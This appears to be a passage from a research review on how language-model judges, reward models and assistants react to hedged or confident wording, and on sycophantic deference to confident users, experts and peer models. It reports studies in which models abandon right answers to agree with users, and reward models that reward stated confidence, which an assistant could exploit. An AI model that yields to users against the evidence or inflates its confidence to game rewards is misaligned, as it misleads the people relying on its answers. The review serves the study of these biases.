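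The researchers conclude that these markers don't bias people and that LLM judges therefore can't simply replace them. The first conclusion holds for people who can check the answer. Graders with a reference answer had little reason to rely on confidence, like advice-takers who can see how accurate an adviser is. People who couldn't check Marvin's answers, however, mostly avoided the hedged ones.

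People use confidence as a substitute for information they lack. A model judge with the reference answer in its prompt has that information, so it is not behaving as people do when it rejects a right answer for being hedged. Such a penalty is weak evidence that the model inherited the human heuristic. The model may be failing to separate whether an answer is right from whether the writer sounds sure.

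Comparing two responses without a reference is closer to the situation where people rely on confidence. But the researchers didn't give people that task, because differences in the graders' knowledge could have affected the results. We therefore don't know whether people would penalize these hedges more or less than the judges did.

The human sample was also too small to rule out a drop of two or three points. On GPT-4's answers, hedging lowered Llama 3 70B's overall accuracy by about one point and GPT-4 Turbo's by about two. The comparison therefore shows a clear difference between people and both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, but not between people and these two judges.

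### Later tests of judges

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven mostly small models score answers to job-interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer came in a hedged version and a version the researchers call confident, which has the same content without the hedges. In the terms used here, it is closer to a plain statement. The confident versions averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The 25.6% in the paper's abstract seems to express the gap as a share of the lower score.)

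The models scored candidates partly on communication, which interviewers may reasonably care about, but hedging also affected what the models wrote about candidates' technical knowledge. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters credited candidates with at least a basic understanding in 7 of 11 interviews without hedges and in 2 of 11 with them. The sample is small, but this result is closer to the confidence heuristic than anything in EMBER, because the model judged speakers' knowledge and rated hedging speakers lower for the same content.

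Assertive wording can also make a text more likely to be chosen when the two texts differ in little else. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries with the same content. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. EMBER's strengtheners had the opposite effect, perhaps because they were stock phrases such as "Confidence level: high", whereas this rewriting changed the tone of the whole summary. The judges had to choose the better summary overall, so some may simply have preferred the assertive style. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts could be due to chance.

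Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer judges on 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. Another model had rewritten each wrong answer to sound certain and each right answer to sound unsure. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The difference in wording therefore rarely led these judges to choose the wrong answer, at least on questions they could probably have answered correctly on their own.

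We can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from the wording, because the researchers didn't test the same pairs with plain wording. The hedging was also uneven, and their example of a hedged answer contains no hedge. Invented citations misled the models more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answers cited made-up research, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance.

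### When a hedge deserves a lower grade

A hedged answer commits to less than a plain one, so it may deserve a lower grade. If someone asks for the first prime number after 50, "I'm not sure, but 53" is less useful than "53" because they may still have to look it up.

How much a judge penalizes a hedged answer depends on the hedge. EMBER's weakeners include "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "Seems unlikely", which together make up about 21% of the hedges in its sampling list. A judge could read the first two as refusals to answer and the last as a denial of the answer it accompanies. A judge that rejected every right answer with one of these phrases would lose about 20 points, roughly what GPT-4o lost on GPT-4's answers. Results for each phrase would show whether this explains GPT-4o's loss. Rejecting these answers would not be enough to explain Llama 3 8B's loss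 of 47 points. The phrases also don't force a judge to reject an answer, since Llama 3 70B graded the same answers and lost only 3 points.

If hedges matter because they express less confidence, they should also reduce the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose "I'm not sure, but 53" expresses 60% confidence and a plain "53" expresses 95%. If 53 is right, the hedged answer gets 0.16 and the plain one 0.0025 on the squared-distance score from the stock forecasts (lower is better). For a wrong answer such as 51, the hedged version gets 0.36 and the plain one 0.90. A grader who rewards well-placed confidence should therefore prefer the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one.

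All five of EMBER's judges, however, were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it was hedged. This could make sense if they treated a hedged answer as no answer, but that is a poor reading of "Not 100% sure". A better test would use pairs of wrong answers, one hedged and one not, because a judge that rewards appropriate doubt should choose the hedged one.

Whether a hedge should change the grade depends on what the grader has to decide.

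| Grading question | Hedged right answer | Hedged wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer match the reference? | Same grade as plain | Same grade as plain |
| Does the text give an answer? | Lower grade only if it declines to answer | Lower grade only if it declines to answer |
| Does the confidence fit the result? | Below plain | Above plain |

A request to judge overall quality mixes these questions. EMBER's instructions to the trivia judges mention "the quality of an answer" before asking whether it is correct based on the reference. The human graders saw the same wording, along with a longer guide, and hedges barely affected their verdicts, so the mention of quality probably explains little of the difference between people and models. A separate verdict for texts that decline to answer would keep "I don't know" from counting as a wrong answer.

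Vague warnings and step-by-step reasoning don't reliably reduce a model's bias against hedged text. Lee and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Llama 3 70B, either warning it that markers of certainty and uncertainty "may be deceiving" or having it reason step by step before deciding. When the model compared two responses, hedging the right one lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points with neither method, 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with the reasoning. When it graded GPT-4's right answers against a reference, hedging them lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points with neither method, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with the reasoning. The researchers say that both methods made the model more robust, but this is true only of the first task.

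Tapwal and colleagues likewise found that having judges work through criteria such as accuracy and fluency increased the influence of assertive wording. Making judges write notes with quotations from the texts, then score from those notes alone, nearly removed that influence. These judges also called most equivalent summaries a tie when they saw no labels, so the method may work partly by letting them avoid a choice that the content doesn't support.

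Yin and colleagues gave judges the clearest instruction, telling them to consider only the factual content and not to penalize an answer for phrases such as "I'm not sure". This roughly halved the errors of the two weaker judges, raising the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b to 96.0% and of Gemma 4 26B to 96.4%. But the right answer was always the one meant to sound unsure, so a judge could also have improved by becoming suspicious of confident answers. To rule this out, researchers would need to include pairs in which the confident answer is right.

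## How models respond to confident users and other models

A user who writes "I'm sure it's London" gives a model evidence that the answer is London and a hint that agreeing would please them. If the model then answers "London", we can't tell which of the two influenced it. Making the user sound surer doesn't separate them, because surer users may have better evidence and may also be more annoyed by a contradiction.

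### Comparing a user with a third party

In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues count as sycophantic only the extra weight that a model gives to a user's opinion over a third party's, since it has less reason to please the third party. They asked models to predict how conversations such as negotiations would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would accept a behavior. The third party's shift is the change in log odds from a prompt with no opinion, and the extra shift for the user is the further change when the opinion is the user's:

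$$\text{user shift}=\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{third party}}}{1-p_{\text{third party}}}$$

A shift of zero means the user's opinion had no more effect than the third party's. With natural logarithms, a shift of 0.62 raises a probability from 50% to 65%.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | -0.04 | 1.16 |
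| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave the user's opinion significantly more weight than an outside opinion. But the two small Llama models responded almost only to the user, which looks like deference, while GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the opinion itself, whoever held it. The effect sizes depend on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they sampled five answers per question instead of one, the 1B model's extra shift for the user fell to 0.35. The comparison may also understate deference, since a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it.

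The researchers varied the speaker's confidence only in a small check on Llama 3.2 3B. When they replaced "believes" with "thinks", the third party's shift was -0.11 and the extra shift for the user was 0.59. With "is pretty sure", these rose to 0.25 and 0.86. The total shift for a user therefore grew from 0.48, which would raise a probability of 50% to 62%, to 1.11, which would raise it to 75%.

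Atwell and colleagues present this only as a sign that their main result holds under other wordings, but it is also a rare test of the same confident phrase from both a user and a third party. More than half of the increase (0.36 of 0.63) also appeared when the third party was speaking, so a tendency to please the user can't easily explain all of it. But the result comes from one small model, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the two phrases was statistically significant.

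### "Very sure" and "not very sure"

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) ran the largest test of how models respond to a user's stated confidence, in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They collected 42,608 factual questions with short answers, about 71% of them from TriviaQA, and asked each question alone, with a right answer from the user, and with a wrong one. They worded the user's answer in 21 ways, including one where the user is "very sure that the answer is X" and one where the user is "not very sure that the answer is X". Both versions then ask the model what it thinks.

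The study covered 14 instruction-tuned, open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, the smallest with one billion parameters. The user's confidence was one of the three features of wording that changed accuracy most. The unsure user was the least persuasive, whether right or wrong.

On the hardest questions, which three reference models had all got wrong, models answered correctly 38% of the time when an unsure user gave them the right answer. They answered correctly at least 50% of the time when the user said "I think the answer is X", which is itself a mild hedge. Expressing doubt therefore lowered accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. People likewise relied much less on Marvin's hedged answers.

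Wrong answers from very sure users had a limited effect on accuracy. Models averaged 57% accuracy with no opinion in the prompt. The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", lowered this to 28%, perhaps because answering it means reporting a shared opinion. The next most damaging, which cited an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points, so "I am very sure" can't have lowered it by more than that on average.

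However, "I am not very sure that the answer is X" can mean either that the user leans toward X without much confidence or that he doubts X. A model that reads it as doubt and moves away from X is following the user. "I'm not very sure, but I'd say X" would have been a clearer test.

Seo and colleagues also separated the results by whether the model's first answer was right. The table averages all 21 wordings over nine topics.

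| First answer | User's answer | Share of final answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 19.5% became wrong |
| Right | Right | 4.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 52.8% became right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.6% became right |

Models adopted right answers much more often than they were misled by wrong ones. Some of the changes were noise, since models gave up 4.5% of their right answers even when the user agreed. Larger models were better at keeping right answers when the user was wrong, but no better at correcting their own mistakes.

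Models also gave way to users more often when they were less likely to know the answer, as they should under Bayes' rule. When the user was wrong, they abandoned 43.8% of their right answers to the hardest questions and 12.2% of those to the easiest. When the user was right, the user's confidence made the most difference on the hardest questions and steadily less on easier ones.

When the user was wrong, his confidence had a smaller effect, which varied little with difficulty. But this comparison may miss part of the effect. Models got most of the hardest questions wrong anyway, so a wrong user could not lower their accuracy much on those questions. If a model switched from its own wrong answer to the user's, its accuracy would not change even though the user had persuaded it. Counting how often the final answer matched the user's would reveal these switches.

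These results could arise because a model treats confidence as evidence or because it is less inclined to contradict a user who is very sure. None of the 21 wordings includes a third party who is very sure, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Seo and colleagues took the idea of varying confidence from Anagnostidis and Bulian's *How Susceptible Are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (2024). They report that it found models were influenced by the speaker's authority and stated confidence, and by whether the speaker gave an explanation. Seo and colleagues also found that confidence influenced models, but users' claims of authority made little difference. They suggest that earlier studies often used disputable questions, such as who the father of physics is, where deferring to an authority makes more sense.

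### When a tentative user gets more agreement

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) found that models agreed more often with tentative users than with confident ones about personal decisions. He asked 106 models about 20 choices, such as what to name a cat, and had them reply only "yes" or "no". One version of the prompt ended "Luna is the better choice, right?" and another "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Models said yes 41% of the time after "right?" and 68% after "maybe?", and 103 of the 106 agreed more with the tentative user. Claude Fable 5 said yes 51% of the time when the user simply asked whether Luna was the better choice, 19% after "right?" and 65% after "maybe?".

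Part of the reason is that the two prompts differ in meaning. Either name might be the better choice, so a model can say yes to "maybe?" for both Luna and Willow. Parikh reduced this problem by using "I should go with Luna" instead, since either name could be good enough, and the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. Most of the remaining gap came from resistance to "right?", which lowered agreement by 17 points compared with the question "Should I go with Luna?"

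When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The models seem to resist the request for confirmation rather than the user's commitment, since "correct?" had much the same effect as "right?". An experimenter who adds "right?" to make users sound sure could therefore find resistance where "I am very sure" would have produced agreement.

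The effect of "right?" also differs between generations of models. Using "right?" instead of asking whether Luna was the better choice made Claude 3 Haiku agree 7 points more often and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agree 39 points less often. The effect moved in this direction in five of the six model families Parikh followed. The trend was weaker when the prompt named both options, and release order didn't predict the effect of "right?" when the user asked whether to go with Luna.

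None of these choices has a right answer, and a "no" may be a refusal to choose, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models take confidence as a sign of knowledge. It mostly measures compliance, which doesn't always rise with the user's confidence. The preference for "maybe?" doesn't seem to come directly from training text. In four openly documented model families, Parikh found no such gap in the base models, but gaps of 10 to 28 points after alignment training.

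### How sure the model already was

Difficulty is only a rough measure of how sure a particular model is. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly by asking seven models each multiple-choice question repeatedly, usually 100 times. They called a model certain if it always gave the same answer. They then gave it a shorter version of the question, let it answer, and offered a new option that was always wrong. The table shows the average rate at which the seven models switched to this option.

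| Subject | Model had always given the same answer | Model's answers had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The difference was largest in economics for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain. GPT-5.4 switched less often in both cases, at 5.5% and 21.9%. Both models also switched more often when uncertain in medical diagnosis, but the difference for GPT-5.4 was only 1.4 percentage points.

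Guo and colleagues attribute switches by models that were certain of their answers to sycophancy learned in alignment training. They attribute the additional switches by uncertain models to lack of knowledge. The sycophancy explanation is doubtful because the prompt in these tests said only "Consider this alternative option", so the user hadn't expressed an opinion to agree with. The model may have taken the request to reconsider as a sign that it was wrong. The researchers also didn't test base models, so they can't show that alignment training caused the switches.

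They then compared this neutral prompt with two others. In the "assertive" prompt, the user says "I believe the correct answer is" the new option. In the "authoritative" prompt, the attending physician or a panel of senior economists has reviewed the question and suggests the new option. Models generally switched more for the assertive prompt than for the neutral one, and most for the authoritative one. In economics, the authoritative prompt increased switching in Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B even when they were certain, but in GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain.

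The "I believe" prompt differs from the neutral one mainly in saying that the user has an opinion at all, and "I believe" is usually classified as a hedge. The authoritative prompt changes the speaker from the user to an expert. Despite their labels, the prompts therefore don't test the effect of confident wording. Testing that would require keeping the same speaker and comparing "I believe" with "I'm certain".

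### Confidence and status

Other studies also change confidence and expertise together. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once normally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. For medical questions, the user claimed to be an experienced physician and "confident" that a wrong option was correct. No version had a confident layperson or a hesitant physician, so we can't separate the effect of the user's confidence from that of his profession.

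The main result, the follow rate, is how often a model's answer matched the user's false claim. It includes cases where the model had already chosen that wrong answer before seeing the claim. Excluding those cases better shows how often the claim changed an answer.

| Model | Matched the false claim | Switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 7.4% |
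| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 76.3% |

GPT-5, the best model tested, switched to the user's wrong answer on only 12 of the 1,302 questions. A confident false claim from a supposed expert had almost no effect on it, at least for multiple-choice questions of this kind.

Comparing results across subjects can't separate the effect of status from that of confidence either. GPT-4 followed 98% of false claims about global facts, where the user said only that he had researched the topic extensively, and 76% of those about professional medicine, where he was a physician. The model may have known less about the global facts, so the difference doesn't show that a title adds little. The wording used to express confidence also differed between subjects, from "I am confident" to "I can assure you".

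Studies that change only the user's claimed expertise find little effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions where the user said "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong option. The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or expert changed this rate by at most 4.4% in any model. Seo and colleagues found that model accuracy varied by no more than 2 points among users who claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none.

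Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models' activations reflected the user's expertise. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average patterns for intermediate and advanced users were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means that two patterns point in the same direction), which fits the small effect of expertise on answers. Prompts with "I believe" produced clearly different patterns from prompts about what someone else believed, and agreement averaged 13.6% higher for the first-person prompts.

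However, the bare opinion swayed all seven models, including at least two base models, Pythia and OPT, so alignment training can't explain the effect in those two. A base model may be repeating an answer that appears in its prompt, which would be imitation rather than trust in the speaker.

Expertise matters much more when it belongs to a third party. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how one, three, five or nine others had answered. The others were friends, human experts or language models. They always agreed with each other and were right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine.

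| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as language models did. In a second experiment, one human and one other language model gave the tested model opposite answers. The tested model changed its first answer on only 4% to 13% of questions. When it did, it moved toward the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, depending on the type of question, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

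Each speaker was described only as having "answered" yes or no, so these differences come from the speakers' status, not from confident wording. It's sensible to expect an expert to be right more often than a friend, and nothing in the prompts indicated that these experts were right only half the time.

Models respond to an expert they hear about but hardly at all to a user who claims to be one. They may discount what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to be a professor. But the wording also differed. Seo and colleagues had even their expert users say "I think the answer is X", while an outside expert "said the answer is X". Wang and colleagues kept "I believe" at every level of user expertise. These hedges may have hidden some of the effect of the user's status.

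An experiment could separate the effects of expertise and certainty by giving models statements from experts and novices who each sound sure or unsure. The replication with restaurant reviews used this design with people and found that sounding certain reliably helped only the experts. A model that inherited the human pattern might show the same difference.

### Advice from other models

Models increasingly work in groups, where one model's mistake can spread if the others accept it too readily. In *CRAwDAD*, models changed their answers more often when an opponent stated higher confidence, but this may be because the more confident opponents made better arguments.

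*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) seems to support that result. It reports that models change their answers most often when their own confidence is low and their "perceived confidence" in a peer is high. But perceived confidence here is the probability the model itself gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer, so it doesn't depend on how the peer expresses itself.

In the experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then saw a peer's answer, which the researchers had picked from the model's list of possibilities. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, 33% when the peer's answer was random and 29% when the peer gave the answer the model had ranked least likely. So models were more likely to switch to an answer they had already rated as plausible. Guo and colleagues found the same for suggestions from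 users.

This plausibility is part of the starting odds in Bayes' formula, while a speaker's confidence is part of the likelihood ratio. The two kinds of confidence in the study are also linked, because a model that gives more probability to its second choice has less left for its first. The result therefore shows that models keep answers to which they give high probability, but it is not evidence for or against the confidence heuristic.

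Status again had an effect when the researchers varied how they described the peer. Models changed their answers 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had a high school diploma. Expertise in the subject made a larger difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. There, models changed their answers 72% of the time for a peer from the right field and 46% for one from another field.

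With several peers, Cho and colleagues found that models changed their answers most often when each peer gave reasons as well as an answer, though the reasons made little difference on questions of opinion. Experiments on confidence between models should therefore keep the peers' reasons the same while varying their confidence.

### Advisers with a stated record

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, come closest to giving a model an adviser's track record. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then showed it the answer of an adviser, described as another language model, and the adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree with any answer.

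They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy. This let them compare each change in confidence with the change prescribed by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which gives 3.9 to 1, or 79%. If the adviser agrees, it multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, which gives 21 to 1, or 95%.

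When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to ideal. In the example, the confidence of a model that reacted this way would fall from 90% to about 63% if the adviser disagreed, but rise only to 96% if he agreed.

Gemma's choices were just as lopsided. With two options, an ideal listener should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at least half the time even at confidence levels well above that accuracy.

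| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal listener switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma gave a good deal of weight to advice it should have ignored. The prompt described the adviser as right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance. Not every switch was a response to the adviser, though, because Gemma also changed some answers when it saw no advice.

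Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser had a better record of accuracy. It switched after 39% of opposing advice when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 points. After correcting for this increase, Kumaran and colleagues still found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice as much weight as it should have. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

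This overreaction affects how we should interpret experiments with confident users. If a model gives too much weight to any disagreement, it may abandon a right answer after a user says "I'm certain it's X" even if the user's certainty had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy but not how sure the adviser sounded, while Seo and colleagues varied confidence without giving a track record. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest studying both confidence and reputation in future work. None of these studies lets the model learn how often a speaker is right when they sound sure and when they don't, as people could in the alien experiment.

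The prompt for the latitude task could easily say that the adviser is right 90% of the time when he says "definitely" and 60% when he says "maybe". If a model is 80% sure of its answer and the adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 31% after "definitely" and to 73% after "maybe". In a second version, the adviser would be right 75% of the time with either word, and the model's confidence should fall to 57% in both cases. If "definitely" still lowered the model's confidence more than "maybe" did, the model would be giving confident wording more weight than the adviser's record justifies.

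## What alignment training changes

Alignment training could make a model favor confident wording even if its training text did not. Researchers have found evidence of this preference in raters, reward models and assistants. Most of that evidence concerns how assistants talk, and we know much less about whether the same training changes whom they believe.

### What raters prefer

People rely most on confidence when they can't check an answer, and raters often can't check the answers they compare. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators judged answers generated to vary in assertiveness. Assertiveness skewed their judgments of errors, making answers seem more factual, and they also preferred the assertive answers. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. These annotators seem to have used the confidence heuristic, so training on such ratings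 could pass it on to a model.

The preference data that developers have used shows a weaker pattern. *Relying on the Unreliable* searched for strengtheners and weakeners in four public datasets of paired texts, one chosen and one rejected.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Chance that a text with this wording was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
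| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if each pair supplies one text to each group. Both kinds of marker counted slightly against a text. In direct comparisons, plain texts beat both strengthened and hedged texts by about 9%, and strengthened texts beat hedged ones by 8%. Raters therefore did not favor a text for including "definitely", much like the people who decided whether to rely on Marvin's answers.

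These counts can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Writers hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse. The data also contains far too little dislike of hedging to explain the researchers' next finding.

### What reward models learn

The researchers took a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets and used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", and didn't name a city. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners -1.86.

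Reward models usually learn from a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If hedged texts win 47.1% of the time, the formula gives a gap of only about 0.12. The reward model's gap between plain and hedged replies was 5.89, which means it would prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time. The gaps aren't fully comparable, because the marker made up the whole reply in the test but only a few words of each text in the datasets. Still, the reward model may have turned the raters' slight preference for plain text into a nearly absolute one.

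Reward models similarly exaggerate preferences for other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict preferences chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. The researchers traced these biases to small imbalances in the training data.

Stated confidence scores also affect rewards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when researchers attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response, all the reward models they tested favored the high score, some more than others. An assistant trained on such rewards could earn a higher reward just by claiming to be sure.

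In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer reward models still have this problem. They tested five models, including the OpenAssistant model, which they call DeBERTa, and the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. Using questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a good grader should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

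The reward models mostly failed to do this. The table shows how often they preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, averaged over the four question sets. It also shows how much less often they preferred a right answer to a wrong one when the right answer was hedged. The "after" columns show results with a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | After |
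|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | -3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | -1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The model that had penalized hedges heavily in 2024 was the least biased of the five. Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-ranked model on the leaderboard, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time when both were direct. When the right answer was hedged, this fell to about 46%, below chance. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions, where it ranked the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version 63% of the time.

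To make the correction, Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages as a "hedging direction". They then removed whatever part of an answer's activations lay along that direction before the model computed its score:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. The correction nearly eliminated the penalty without creating a general preference for hedging. A model still preferred the direct version of the right answer when it could already tell that answer from the wrong ones. When it couldn't, it usually preferred the hedged version, though not on every question set. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before and after the correction.

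A similar correction for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" worked less reliably. Ideally, a reward model would prefer the "high" label only on questions where it ranks the right answer first. Before the correction, the correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness was at most 0.35. Full correction raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it removed useful information from that model's response to the labels. A half-strength correction avoided this loss.

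### How assistants end up talking

Fein and colleagues didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias gets passed on. One way to find out is to compare models before and after preference training, the stage that uses a reward model's scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* makes this comparison for GPT-3 and Llama 2. Most of its prompts asked the models to say how sure they were. The base versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the versions with preference training used more strengtheners.

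The evidence for blaming preference training comes from a single model, text-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned it on instructions but not on preferences, and it still used more weakeners. In the Llama 2 comparison, the chat version had gone through both kinds of tuning, so either could have caused the change.

A model may also learn to sound sure from instruction data, before any rater compares its answers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in three of them, though neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest group in most of the datasets.

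*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three families on three reasoning benchmarks and found that tuning raised the models' confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between how confident models sound and the probabilities they give their answers. It was 0.26 for base models and about zero for tuned ones, partly because tuned models often had both kinds of confidence near the maximum. That leaves little variation to correlate and makes it harder to tell from a model's wording which of its answers are weaker.

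Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian et al. in which preference training made models' probabilities less well calibrated but made the confidence they stated in numbers better calibrated. "Overconfident" can therefore describe a model's wording, its stated percentages or its internal probabilities, and training may shift these in different directions.

Preference training can increase hedging if the preferences reward it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences based on an LLM judge's ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Afterward, the model used "appears to be" and similar phrases about twice as often across three tests for invented details,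 and "seems to be" about four times as often. The share of responses containing any hedge also rose. The judge may have preferred cautious descriptions to confident mentions of objects that weren't in the picture, although many LLM judges penalize hedges in factual answers.

Current assistants still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that, across five open-weight models, 75.3% of wrong answers overall had no hedge, with rates ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

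The researchers also removed essential information from each question. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the complete questions, but this difference could be due to chance. The models were mostly guessing whom the question was about and rarely showed it in their wording.

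The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether alignment training made the assistants sound this way. The raters also grouped statements containing words such as "likely" with plain statements, so some of the answers they counted as unhedged expressed mild doubt.

Even when assistants hedge, the same phrase can indicate different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured 13 models' confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which a model used a given marker, such as "I think". If the marker had a stable meaning for a model, its average on one task should predict the model's confidence when it uses the marker on another.

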